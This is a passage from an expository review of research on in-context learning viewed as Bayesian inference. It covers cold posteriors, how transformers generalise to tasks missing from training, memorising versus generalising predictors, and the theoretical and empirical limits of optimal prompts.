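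On a standard image classification task, accuracy and log loss improved at temperatures below 0.1. Even a temperature of 0.0001 gave better results than ordinary Bayes. On a film review classification task, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect and argued that it indicates a problem with the prior, the likelihood or the method of computing the posterior.

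One proposed cause of the cold posterior effect is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) concludes that the effect largely results from this practice and that cold posteriors are otherwise unnecessary and sometimes harmful. However, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) cites later work in which the effect persisted even when the model treated augmentation properly.

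Cheng and colleagues left out augmentation and tested four types of prior with several approximations to the posterior on three image datasets. The prior made little difference, but the approximation mattered a great deal. The effect was pronounced for methods that treat the weights as independent, which can overestimate how uncertain the predictions should be. A lower temperature can compensate for that.

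*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) gives a more general condition. A wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it follows the data too loosely. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression learner had the opposite problem of fitting accidental details. So knowing that a model is misspecified is not enough to decide whether to raise or lower η.

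### How much weight language models give to examples

Nobody sets η when writing a prompt, but researchers can estimate how quickly a model's behaviour responds to examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a formula that, for one task against its rivals, amounts to

log posterior odds = log prior odds + K × n × log (P⁺/P⁻)

Here n is the number of examples, P⁺ is the probability the task assigns to one of its own examples, and P⁻ is the probability the rivals assign to it. The efficiency coefficient K appears in the same place in the formula as η.

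Arora and colleagues tested the formula on small transformers trained on the kind of synthetic data Xie and colleagues designed, with five equally common sources. Fitted to the whole learning curve, the formula had an average error of 2.8% of the mean probability, slightly worse than the 2.7% of the best alternative. But when fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the next best formula. The estimated priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should be for equally common sources.

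K generally rose with the length of the examples, so it reflects both how much information an example contains and how fully the model uses it. A low K is therefore not in itself a sign of tempering. A constant K, like a fixed η, doesn't change what the model converges on.

By contrast, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* uses the formula b + γN^(1−α), which has diminishing returns because the average weight of each of N examples is N^(−α). The table compares this with a fixed η and with Miller and Dunson's limit, using settings that roughly agree at 100 examples. Each entry is the number of full-weight examples that would have the same effect.

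| Examples in the prompt | Fixed η = 0.25 | N^(1−α) with α = 0.3 | Limit of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 126 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 631 | 33 |

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and five sets of yes-or-no questions whose example answers matched a particular persona. On held-out data, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The researchers also added a vector to the model's internal activations, which counts as a change in the prior in their formula. They then predicted how many examples it would take to make the new behaviour more probable than the old, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed numbers. Results were similar when the model had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial sentences.

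These are fits to average behaviour, with parameters estimated from the same kind of data, so they describe the discount without explaining it. The discount may even be sensible, because examples in a prompt often resemble one another, and a learner that expects this should give the hundredth example less weight than the first.

The fits also don't establish that the evidence grows without limit, because the prompts contained at most 128 examples. Between 10 and 128 examples, a curve with a limit of 100, suitably rescaled, stays within 10% of N^0.7. At 1,000 examples, N^0.7 would be almost three times as high. The difference hardly matters for most users, because if each full-weight example is worth 0.5 nats, even the curve with a limit can eventually overcome prior odds of 1 to 90 billion.

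## What transformers do with tasks they were not trained on

Suppose a transformer was trained only on sequences of stars and dots in which each symbol is a star with probability one-third or two-thirds. In *A Research Question*, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár asks what this model will predict on a sequence where the probability is one-half.

An exact Bayesian predictor that allows only the two training rates has the same problem as the earlier learner, which allowed only 40% and 60% heads and was given a fair coin. After 100 symbols, it typically favours one of the two wrong rates by about 1,000 to 1, which then adds 0.085 bits per symbol to its loss. A model that kept both rates at equal weight would predict one-half and have no extra loss.

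Training hardly distinguishes between these two models. About one in 4,500 training sequences of 100 symbols contains exactly 50 stars, and about one in 10^27 sequences of 1,000 symbols contains exactly 500. Log loss depends only on sequences that occur in training, so networks with almost identical training loss could behave very differently on these rare sequences. They might keep applying Bayes' rule, predict better than it, or produce nonsense. Huszár calls this behaviour non-identifiable. The theorems about missing tasks therefore describe a transformer only if it still acts like a Bayesian learner outside its training data, which only experiments can establish.

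### A case where the transformer follows the wrong model

Feder and Urbanke's coin experiment was close to Huszár's set-up, but they trained one model on two biases and tested it only on those two. They did test another model outside its training family. Each of its 64 symbols stood for a pair of values, like the row and column of a square on a chessboard. In training, the row and column changed independently. Every sequence had new transition probabilities, but each symbol kept the same row and column.

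The test used shuffled labels for the squares, so the rows and columns the model had learned to read no longer changed independently. A Bayesian predictor that assumes independence can only find the nearest hypothesis, and its extra loss never disappears. Feder and Urbanke calculated that this loss would approach 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, it was 2.299 bits for the exact Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer. With less predictable sequences, the calculated limit was 0.966 bits, and the losses were 1.039 and 1.040, respectively.

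At that point, a learner that allowed any pattern of moves between squares would have seen each square only about 16 times on average, so it would also have made large errors, but those errors would have kept falling.

The transformer also adapted slowly when the task changed partway through. Feder and Urbanke replaced the transition probabilities for both rows and columns after 256 symbols. At symbol 1,024, the transformer was still losing an extra 0.350 bits per symbol. This was about twice the extra loss when they replaced only one of the two, as Bayes' rule implies. By analogy, if a user changes their mind midway through a long conversation, the earlier messages may still count as evidence for the old task.

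### Regression with a finite list of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports the founding experiment on new tasks. Each task is a set of eight weights. An input has eight numbers, and the output is their weighted sum plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The transformer sees up to 16 examples and predicts the next output. It was trained on a fixed list of tasks drawn from a normal distribution and tested on new tasks from the same distribution.

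The researchers compared the transformer with two reference predictors. One is Bayes' rule with the training list as its hypothesis space. It averages the predictions of the listed tasks, giving each a weight of

weight ∝ exp[−(sum of its squared errors on the examples) / (2 × 0.25)]

The first predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks. The second is ridge regression, which chooses the eight weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. With the right penalty, this is the same as Bayes' rule with a normal prior over all possible sets of weights, so the prior's support includes every new task.

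The difference is easiest to see with one weight instead of eight. Suppose the list contains only "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and the user wants to multiply by 1.8. The table shows the multiplier each predictor uses, assuming the squared inputs average 1 and the noise cancels out.

| Examples | Bayes over the list | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.44 |
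| 2 | 1.08 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.77 |

Bayes over the list starts close to the intended task by luck and moves away from it as the examples accumulate, while ridge regression starts with no information about the task and gets closer to it.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like Bayesian inference over the list of those tasks. It performed very well on them but poorly on new ones, because further examples led it towards whichever training task fitted them best. With longer lists, it moved towards ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, it matched ridge regression on new tasks, so further examples led it to the new task. Bayesian inference over the same list still performed much worse.

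Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks halfway between two training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the transformer did no better on these than a Bayesian estimator whose prior covered only those 32 tasks. With 1,024, it did better than the corresponding Bayesian estimator but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

To test whether a model memorises the list when it sees each task often enough, the researchers increased the number of training sequences without adding tasks. The extra training made the model more like Bayes over the list below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. Even in the shortest of these runs, a model trained on 32,768 tasks saw about 3,900 sequences per task. The models that generalised did worse on their training tasks than a predictor that had memorised them.

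Poor memory of the list does not fully explain the result. The researchers blurred the Bayesian predictor's list by replacing each task with a small cloud of similar ones, and the transformer still did better than this predictor, even with the cloud size that worked best on new tasks.

The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights, from about 2^14 tasks with 8 weights to about 2^16 with 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible weights grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the transformer needed far fewer tasks than a predictor that can only choose from a list. Penalising large network parameters lowered the threshold, and making a small model wider or deeper raised it.

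However, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Above the threshold, the model had learned the family its tasks came from and could find other members of it. Feder and Urbanke's shuffled board was a task from outside the family their transformer was trained on. That transformer had seen new transition probabilities in every training sequence, which is as diverse as training within one family can be, but it still could not drop the assumption of independence.

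### New combinations of familiar parts

Most prompts probably fall between these cases. A model that knows how to add, double and look for pairs may not know the scoring rule of the family's card game. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) studied a similar situation with functions built from ten inputs. Multiplying two inputs together gives 55 possible products, including squares. Each family of functions used ten of these products, so there are about 29 billion possible families.

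Transformers were trained on between 10 and 5,000 of the families. With few families in training, they did badly on new ones. With more, they came close to matching lasso, a regression method that starts with all 55 products and looks for a solution that uses only a few. Eventually they did equally well on familiar and new families, although even 5,000 is a tiny fraction of the total. As in the regression experiment, performance on the training families got worse as performance on new ones improved.

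The same researchers found that transformers match Bayesian predictions closely when the test tasks are familiar. In one experiment, each regression task had a first weight of either 3 or −3, and the other weights varied. The transformer's errors were almost identical to those of the exact Bayesian predictor at every prompt length, as were the regression weights implied by its answers. In another experiment, the functions were sums of waves. The transformer preferred low frequencies only if they were more common in training, and high frequencies when those were more common.

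Models can also lose some of their ability to generalise during training. Panwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a list of regression tasks and followed the models over time. With lists of 128 to 2,048 tasks, the models at first matched ridge regression on new tasks. As training continued, they lost part of this ability and ended between the two reference predictors. The list of tasks stayed the same throughout, so the training tasks alone don't determine how a model handles an unfamiliar task.

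### Memorising and generalising at the same time

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the effect of diversity and the forgetting. They call Bayesian inference over the list of training tasks the memorising predictor, and Bayesian inference over the whole family of tasks the generalising predictor. They trained transformers on three kinds of task: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, and labelling items. In the labelling task, the memorising predictor recalls each item's label from training and ignores the labels in the prompt, so a user could not get different labels from it by adding demonstrations.

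In their account, a model's output is a weighted average of the two predictors, with

log odds for memorising = γN^(1−α) × (its advantage in training loss) − (its extra complexity)

Here N is the number of training steps, and α and γ set how quickly the evidence from training accumulates. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and the data it needs. A third fitted parameter controls how strongly complexity counts. A longer list makes the memorising predictor more complex, which favours generalising, but longer training gives more weight to the memorising predictor's lower loss and eventually favours memorising.

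With its three parameters fitted once for each set of 11 training runs, the formula predicted the models' outputs closely. For regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. In all three kinds of task, the estimated weight of the memorising predictor had a correlation of at least 0.98 with how close the model actually was to that predictor.

The weights in this formula depend on training, not on the prompt. In the example above, a model that gave each predictor half the weight would multiply by about 1.39 after 16 examples and by 1.4 after any larger number, although the user wants 1.8. A Bayesian learner that gave both predictors some prior probability would shift its weight to the generalising one as the prompt got longer. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, so it is still unknown whether models given new tasks would keep producing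 answers between those of the two predictors.

Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to the generalising predictor. In runs of 100,000 steps with lists of 256 and 512 tasks, models that still generalised well moved closer to both predictors, but faster towards the memorising one. They infer that memorising would probably win after very long training. Their formula implies that the time this takes grows faster than the number of tasks, and could become infinite if the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

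The evidence for long lists is less clear. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller model four times as long, for 2 million steps, and its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

### Known and new tasks inside the network

If a single model can do both kinds of inference, it may use different parts of its internal state for each. Yan, Yang and Zhong tested this in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* with loaded dice, linear regression and Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. Three common tasks made up 90% of the training data, and a varying number of rare tasks made up the rest.

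For known tasks, the network's hidden state was close to a weighted average of task vectors, directions that each represent one task. The weights in this average closely matched the exact Bayesian posterior. When the researchers replaced them with random weights, the outputs moved towards the predictions that the random weights implied. For dice, the KL divergence from those predictions fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

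When training had included many rare tasks, the hidden states for new tasks lay almost at right angles to these task vectors. The researchers then suppressed each set of directions in turn, and the table shows how much of the benefit of context disappeared. Values above 100% mean that the model performed worse than it did without context.

| | Known-task directions suppressed: known tasks | Known-task directions suppressed: new tasks | New-task directions suppressed: known tasks | New-task directions suppressed: new tasks |
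|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Each intervention damaged mainly one kind of inference. Suppressing random directions had little effect on new tasks.

Yan and colleagues also examined why longer lists of rare tasks lead to generalisation. When they kept the amount of data per rare task constant as the list grew, the models no longer switched to generalising, at least within the range they could test. Wider networks and longer training only delayed the switch. Limited data per task was therefore the main cause of generalisation. This fits Wurgaft and colleagues' view that models memorise once the training evidence is strong enough.

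The geometric picture does not hold for a bracket language. Each task was a balanced string of ten pairs of brackets, scattered in order among random symbols. To predict the next bracket, a model has to keep track of the earlier ones. The trained transformer did this almost perfectly, but its hidden state encoded the whole sequence of brackets so far, rather than a task vector plus information about recent symbols. The full sequence left about 3% of the variation in the hidden state unexplained, compared with 58% to 84% for the number of open brackets alone.

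Because the model did not fail at the bracket task, the result is evidence against task vectors as a general mechanism, but not against the Bayesian description of behaviour. The task-vector account did hold for Markov chains that depend on up to ten previous symbols. Code and long documents contain nested structure that can depend on much earlier text, and the researchers leave open which kinds of natural data allow a compact summary of the task.

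### Non-Bayesian, or Bayesian with a broader prior?

Raventós and colleagues call the generalising model non-Bayesian because it departs from Bayes' rule with the training tasks as its prior. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a prior over the whole family of tasks, and that a learner that favours simple predictors could reasonably arrive at it. The two groups agree almost entirely about what the models do, except on the effect of very long training, but they disagree about whether "the prior" should mean the frequencies of tasks in training or the assumptions implicit in the trained model's predictions.

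The second meaning is more useful to someone writing a prompt, because it determines what the model converges on as examples are added. Enough informative examples will identify the new task if the model acts on the broader prior, which gives that task nonzero probability, but not if it acts on the training list, which gives it none.

A single Bayesian prior can also produce both kinds of behaviour. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) assume that training tasks come in clusters, with some variation around each centre. Examples then change the probability of each cluster, which amounts to retrieving a familiar skill, and shift the estimate of the task within a cluster, which amounts to learning a new one. Retrieval dominates when there are few examples.

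Suppose the multipliers 1 and 3 in the earlier example are the centres of two equally likely clusters, each a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. The user still wants 1.8.

| Examples | Multiplier used | Distance from 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.58 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 0.05 |

The error more than doubles before it falls, because the first few examples point to the wrong familiar task. Lin and Lee suggest this explains "early ascent", the temporary rise in error with a few examples that Xie and colleagues also saw. A user who stopped after four examples would conclude that examples increase the error. A learner restricted to the two centres would behave much the same at first, but would never recover.

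Calling a model Bayesian tells us little, however, if researchers can choose the prior after seeing the behaviour. *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) studies which sequences of beliefs could come from someone who applies Bayes' rule with a possibly wrong model of the evidence. If that model is correct, the average posterior must equal the prior, so beliefs can't be expected to move in a particular direction. If the model can be wrong, it is enough for the prior to be a mixture of the average posterior and some other distribution, which Molavi describes as the prior containing a "grain" of the average posterior.

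This condition is very weak. Suppose a learner starts with a belief of 0.9 in "capital" and ends with an average belief of 0.2 across the prompts it receives. The prior is a mixture of one part average posterior and seven parts complete certainty, since (0.2 + 7 × 1.0) / 8 = 0.9. The beliefs are therefore consistent with those of a Bayesian who expected seven in eight prompts to prove that the task was "capital" but received none of them.

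The condition rules out essentially nothing when the set of possibilities is finite and each has positive prior probability. It does rule out belief in something that had a prior of zero and, when the possibilities are unbounded, some patterns such as posteriors with heavier tails than the prior. Molavi concludes that testing for Bayesian updating may not be feasible in many settings.

The experiments on small transformers avoid this problem because the researchers know what the models were trained on. Feder and Urbanke could calculate the loss on the shuffled board from the training family alone, and the transformer could have failed to match it. Nobody can do the same for a large language model, because its training text doesn't come with a list of tasks and their frequencies.

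### Checking language models against their own probabilities

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, take the prior, the likelihood and the posterior from the language model itself. Suppose a model gives a remark 20 times as much probability if the speaker is a chemist as if the speaker is a lawyer. After reading the remark, its odds for "chemist" over "lawyer" should be 20 times as high as before. The researchers measured the correlation between the logarithms of the expected and actual changes in odds across 6,460 comparisons.

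All the models, which came from five families, did better than chance. The correlation ranged from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. It generally rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.91 between it and the logarithm of the number of parameters. However, Imran and colleagues cite earlier work that used a different measure and found no such improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

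Every model updated too little. For a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the change was on average about 0.46 times the expected one, so a remark that should raise the odds by a factor of 20 would typically raise them by a factor of about 4. This resembles a tempered posterior, but the researchers suspect the updates were small partly because the text of the evidence was much less probable than the text of the options it bore on.

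The correlation is a limited test of whether specification works, because it can't distinguish a model that will reach the intended task from one that will settle confidently on another. A learner that gave all evidence half its proper weight would still score 1, and so would a learner with a badly wrong prior or wrong likelihoods, as long as it applied them consistently.

### From small transformers to large language models

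The main result that seems likely to carry over is that a model given an unfamiliar task can either settle on the nearest known task or learn the new one. The thresholds do not carry over. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks or measure their diversity. Model size may also have opposing effects. Larger models usually learn from more varied text, which favours generalising, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more.

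Some patterns do appear in larger models. Yan and colleagues tested 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on familiar word tasks, such as finding antonyms or translating into French, and on unnatural variants that altered the input word or the answer. As the number of examples grew, the hidden states for familiar tasks moved towards the corresponding task vectors, while the hidden states for the variants stayed nearly at right angles to those vectors. Gemma-3-4B was an exception. The researchers did not intervene on these models, and a hidden state away from the known task vectors does not prove that the model has worked out the new task.

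Lin and Lee tested whether a few wrongly labelled examples in a prompt would improve a model's answers and more would make them worse. A few could help because their inputs can point to a familiar task even if the labels are wrong, but with more examples the model should begin to learn the wrong labels. The pattern appeared in Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Llama 2 and GPT-4.

Other features of language models don't fit the simple account. The order of the examples doesn't affect an exact Bayesian predictor in Panwar and colleagues' tasks, but they note that it strongly affects language models. Prompts can also be longer than the sequences a model was trained on. *Universal priors* (2026) models transformers' behaviour at these lengths as Bayes' rule with discounted evidence.

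The small transformers also have to infer the task and answer in one pass. Current large models can write out possible rules, check them against the examples and discard the ones that fail. Such reasoning determined whether models succeeded in Nguyen and colleagues' test with descriptions whose reliability was stated. A model that misses the card game's scoring rule in a single pass might find it by reasoning, if it tries a rule about pairs.

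## What the best possible prompt can and cannot do

When a prompt fails on a large language model, it is hard to know whether a better one would have worked, because nobody can try every prompt. On toy problems with an exact Bayesian predictor, researchers can work out what the best prompt would achieve.

Genewein and colleagues call a prompt optimal if, after reading it, the model predicts as well as the best predictor built specifically for the target. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, they argue that a prompt can get as close to this as anyone likes if the target is a single task in the prior's support:

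P_target(task*) = 1 and P_training(task*) > 0

A long enough prompt can then concentrate the posterior on that task, so the weighted average of all the tasks' predictions becomes that task's prediction. The condition guarantees that a good prompt exists, but the prompt may be long, and a user may never find it.

### Targets that mix several tasks

Suppose half of a shop's customers want one-line answers and half want full explanations. The shop wants the model to start with both styles equally likely, then settle on one based on how each customer writes. This target is a mixture of two tasks, and prompting can fail to produce it even if the model can do each task well.

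In the coin version, a source picks a coin with either a 20% or an 80% chance of heads and flips it repeatedly. The ideal predictor starts by predicting heads with 50% probability and soon puts almost all its probability on one coin. A predictor trained on coins of every bias, all equally common, has a posterior with a single peak after any prompt of heads and tails. After ten heads and ten tails, that peak is at 50%, which is wrong for both coins. Genewein and colleagues show that the posterior has a single peak whenever the prior and the likelihood are log-concave, a property that rules out two separate peaks.

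In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) looked for the best prompts for such mixtures, allowing up to 100 flips in the prompt and 100 to predict. For coins with 40% and 60% heads, the best prompt was 11 heads and 11 tails, because a broad peak at 50% covers both fairly well. For 20% and 80%, the best prompt was no prompt. The remaining loss is modest in this example, about 2.3 bits over 256 flips in Feder and Urbanke's earlier experiment.

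There are exceptions. If the prior allows only two coins, with one-third and two-thirds heads, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails leaves both equally likely. A learner can also treat a mixture as a single task if its hypothesis space includes sources that switch coins from one stretch to the next. Genewein and colleagues show that such a learner can learn the mixture from a prompt made of longer and longer samples from it. For the shop, this would mean pasting in whole conversations, each with one consistent customer, instead of separate answers. Whether a language model would learn the mixture from them depends on whether it learned to expect such collections.

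An idealised learner that gives some prior probability to every computable source can be prompted to approximate any computable target. But the prompts may have to be very long, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether short ones exist.

### Substantially new tasks

Prompting can also fail when the target needs behaviour that none of the training tasks provides. The family's card game is an example if its scoring rule has a prior of zero. A coin bias that never occurred in training doesn't require new behaviour, as long as the training biases covered the whole range. Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what counts as substantially new for a large language model. In the earlier regression experiments, a prompt could get the model to perform even tasks missing from the training list, once that list was long enough.

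### Hard prompts, soft prompts and weight tuning

Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on a small transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network with memory. They trained both on sequences of 100 flips from coins of random bias, then tried to adapt them to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time and to an equal mixture of coins that land heads 20% and 80% of the time.

The study compared hard prompts, soft prompts and weight tuning. A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, here heads and tails, and the study tested all 64 sequences of six flips. A soft prompt consists of vectors that gradient descent tunes directly and that need not match any token. Weight tuning changes either all of the network's weights or a small set of added ones, as in LoRA.

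For the single coin, the soft prompt of six vectors reached the optimum, but no hard prompt of six flips did. Six flips are too few because an ideal predictor with this training gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips, so one head gives 25% and no heads gives 12.5%. One head in eight flips gives exactly 20%, but another head on the next flip would raise the prediction to 27%. After 19 heads in 98 flips, the prediction is also 20%, and another head raises it only to 20.8%. A longer hard prompt would therefore work, as the theory requires.

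For the mixture, no prompt of either kind reached the optimum. The soft prompt did better than no prompt, but lengthening it from six vectors to 25 made little difference. Tuning all the weights reached the optimum, as did LoRA on the transformer. Soft prompts put the network into states that no text can produce, so the Bayesian theory does not strictly cover them, but they were still limited in the way it predicts.

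Soft prompts also have effects that the theory doesn't explain. They made an untrained transformer, with random weights, predict quite well on the mixture, although its performance fell rapidly beyond the 50 flips used for tuning. They did almost nothing for an untrained LSTM.

Weight tuning can change the model's prior, which a prompt can't do, but it requires access to the weights and can make the model worse at what it did before.

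### How much a fixed transformer can take in

A prompt can also fail because the network's capacity is limited, whatever its prior. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, prove that the number of input-output pairs a transformer can reliably memorise from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and that no prompt can raise this number above a certain limit. Both results hold for any fixed transformer and for both hard and soft prompts.

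Earlier theorems seem to contradict this by showing that prompts can make a transformer compute almost any function, but their proofs use transformers with weights built for the purpose. Meyer and colleagues calculate that one such construction would need a prompt more than 10^(10^640) long to memorise two short pairs.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives related limits for text prompts, and one of them follows from counting. For a given query, each prompt can give at most one answer a probability above one-half. There are far fewer ten-token prompts than 20-token answers, so no ten-token prompt can make most of those answers that probable. The count includes all strings, even random ones. A short prompt can still produce a long answer that is already likely under the model, which is what most users want.

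Very long prompts have a different problem. If two queries have the same length and end in the same token, the model's responses to them become more similar as the prompt in front of them grows, until the model gives both the same answer. Yu and colleagues prove that this happens at some length for every transformer of the kind they study, but their theorem doesn't give that length for any particular model. They recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's, though they prove only that some transformers avoid both problems at such lengths.

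### The best prompt may not look like the task

Even when a good prompt exists, it may not be the one a sensible user would write. Wenliang and colleagues trained over 1,000 small networks on sequences made up of two symbols and compared them with exact Bayesian predictors. The sequences were short enough to try every prompt up to a maximum length, typically 5, 10 or 15 symbols.

One training source is the earlier pair of coins, with 20% and 70% heads. Suppose the user wants the model to predict the 70% coin. The best prompt is all heads, rather than the natural choice of a sample with about 70% heads, because each tail is evidence for the other coin.

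| Prompt of five flips | Prediction for heads | How often the 70% coin produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 heads | 69.9% | 17% |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 69.1% | 36% |
| 3 heads, 2 tails | 62.9% | 31% |
| 2 heads, 3 tails | 39.6% | 13% |

An unusual prompt's advantage shrinks as prompts get longer. At ten flips, seven heads and three tails give 69.9%, while ten heads give 70.0%. If the target is in the prior's support, an unusual prompt mainly reduces the number of tokens needed.

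The best prompt also depends on the training data. Suppose a model has to predict ten flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the prompt can contain up to ten flips. If the model was trained equally on coins of every bias, the best prompt is seven heads and three tails. If coins that favour tails were more common in training, the best prompt is eight heads and two tails. The target is the same in both cases, so nobody could work out the best prompt from the target alone.

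When the target is missing from the hypothesis space, an accurate sample can be much worse than a misleading one. With the same two coins, a user who wants 60% heads could show the model six heads and four tails, which match the target exactly, but the model would then predict 68.7%, as before. Five heads and five tails describe a fair coin, yet they lead the model to predict 59.8%. This is the best prompt for predicting one flip when the maximum prompt length is anywhere from ten to 34 flips. When the maximum is from three to nine, the best prompt is two heads and a tail.

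This success doesn't last, because the flips that follow the prompt are also evidence, and they move the model towards the 70% coin, as the earlier calculation for these coins implies. The best prompt for predicting the next flip is therefore not the best for predicting the next hundred. Wenliang and colleagues found that the length of the best prompt rose and fell with no obvious pattern as the number of flips to predict increased, until the best prompt became all heads.

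As the maximum prompt length increased, the best length also stayed the same over long ranges and then jumped. Someone who tried prompts of up to nine flips would conclude that three are enough, and would miss the better prompt of ten. Several studies of language models have reported that short prompts work best, but Wenliang and colleagues suggest that those researchers may not have tried enough longer prompts.

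### Why more test data may not identify the best prompt

In practice, people choose between prompts by testing them on a sample of the task. Wenliang and colleagues found that a larger sample doesn't always make the right choice more likely.

The simplest case again uses a model whose prior includes the 20% and 70% coins and a user who wants the 70% coin. The user scores every prompt of up to five flips by how well the model predicts single flips after reading it. By the paper's formula, the user's chance of choosing the true best prompt, five heads, is 65% with a sample of ten flips, 55% with 100, 57% with 1,000 and 68% with 10,000.

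With ten flips, any sample with at least seven heads leads to the right choice. With 100, the sample needs at least 70 heads, and even 69 makes another prompt look better. But wrong choices affect the prediction less as the sample grows. Choosing four heads instead of five, for example, lowers it only from 69.9% to 69.7%. A user who only wants good predictions needn't worry about this, but someone who studies the winning prompt to learn what the model responds to could be misled.

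Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no method can find it efficiently in every case unless P equals NP.

They also bound the difference between a prompt's success rate on the test sample and its success rate on the whole task. The required sample size grows in proportion to the prompt's length, because a longer prompt offers more ways to fit the sample by chance. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their formula requires about 94,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a difference of at most ten percentage points. This guarantee covers the worst case for any transformer and any task, so ordinary prompts may need far fewer examples. Still, if a user keeps adding clauses until a prompt passes the same five test cases, those passes give little reason to expect it to work on other cases.

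### When expert demonstrations are not the best prompt

Wenliang and colleagues tested whether demonstrations by an expert make a model behave like one. They used a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out.

The researchers trained networks on records of players with different levels of skill. Each record began with eight plays on one pair of machines, followed by 300 plays by the same player on a new pair. The opening plays therefore showed only how skilled the player was, and nothing about the new machines. The researchers wanted to find the eight plays that would make the model win as much as possible in the next 300. With two machines and two outcomes per play, there were 65,536 possible prompts, and they tried them all.

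In the best prompts, the player tries one machine, loses, then switches to the other and wins on every play until the end, though the outcome of the last play makes no difference. Demonstrations by the most skilled type of player in the training data led to lower winnings than these prompts, and lower even than a handwritten prompt with no exploration. They had to be about four times as long to match the best prompts.

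The best prompts work because they make skill easy to recognise. When one machine has just lost and the other keeps winning, a skilled player will almost certainly stay with the winner, while an unskilled one will often switch. In a typical expert game the machines are more alike, so a sensible choice is harder to tell from a random one.

The best prompt is a true demonstration, since an expert could have played its eight plays, and it is unusually informative, like Turkey → Istanbul in the example with capitals and largest cities. Wenliang and colleagues suggest including demonstrations from easy or even trivial situations if they clearly show the desired quality. But in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, adding trivial cases made a misspecified learner worse.

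### Checks on language models

Wenliang and colleagues also looked for similar patterns in GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They trained both models further on film reviews, then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, to write candidate prompts. The best prompt was the one that most improved the small models' predictions of real positive or negative reviews.

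For GPT-2, "Already forgetting about it." was among the best prompts for both positive and negative reviews. Gemma's best prompts mostly matched the intended sentiment, such as "Fantastic." for positive reviews and "Regrettable." for negative ones, but "Hooey." was also among them. The researchers needed about 1,700 reviews for a 50% chance of identifying one of the best prompts, while work on prompt optimisation typically uses around 200 examples.

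The winning prompts averaged about three words. This may be due to the task rather than to prompting in general, because a longer prompt that praises the animation would fit reviews of most other films badly. The best prompt for reproducing one particular review would be long and contain the review itself. The search also covered only prompts that Gemini wrote, so better ones may exist.

### Describing a task and steering a model to it

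A prompt can describe a task accurately to a human reader without making the model do it. Wenliang and colleagues express this difference by splitting a prompt's value into two parts:

value = information about the wanted output − mismatch with the model

The first term is how much someone could learn about the wanted output from the prompt if they knew how the user chooses prompts. The second is the mismatch between that person's predictions and the model's, measured by KL divergence. Users can judge the information in a prompt by reading it, but the mismatch depends on the model's training, which they can't see. Adding accurate detail increases the information but may leave the mismatch unchanged or increase it.

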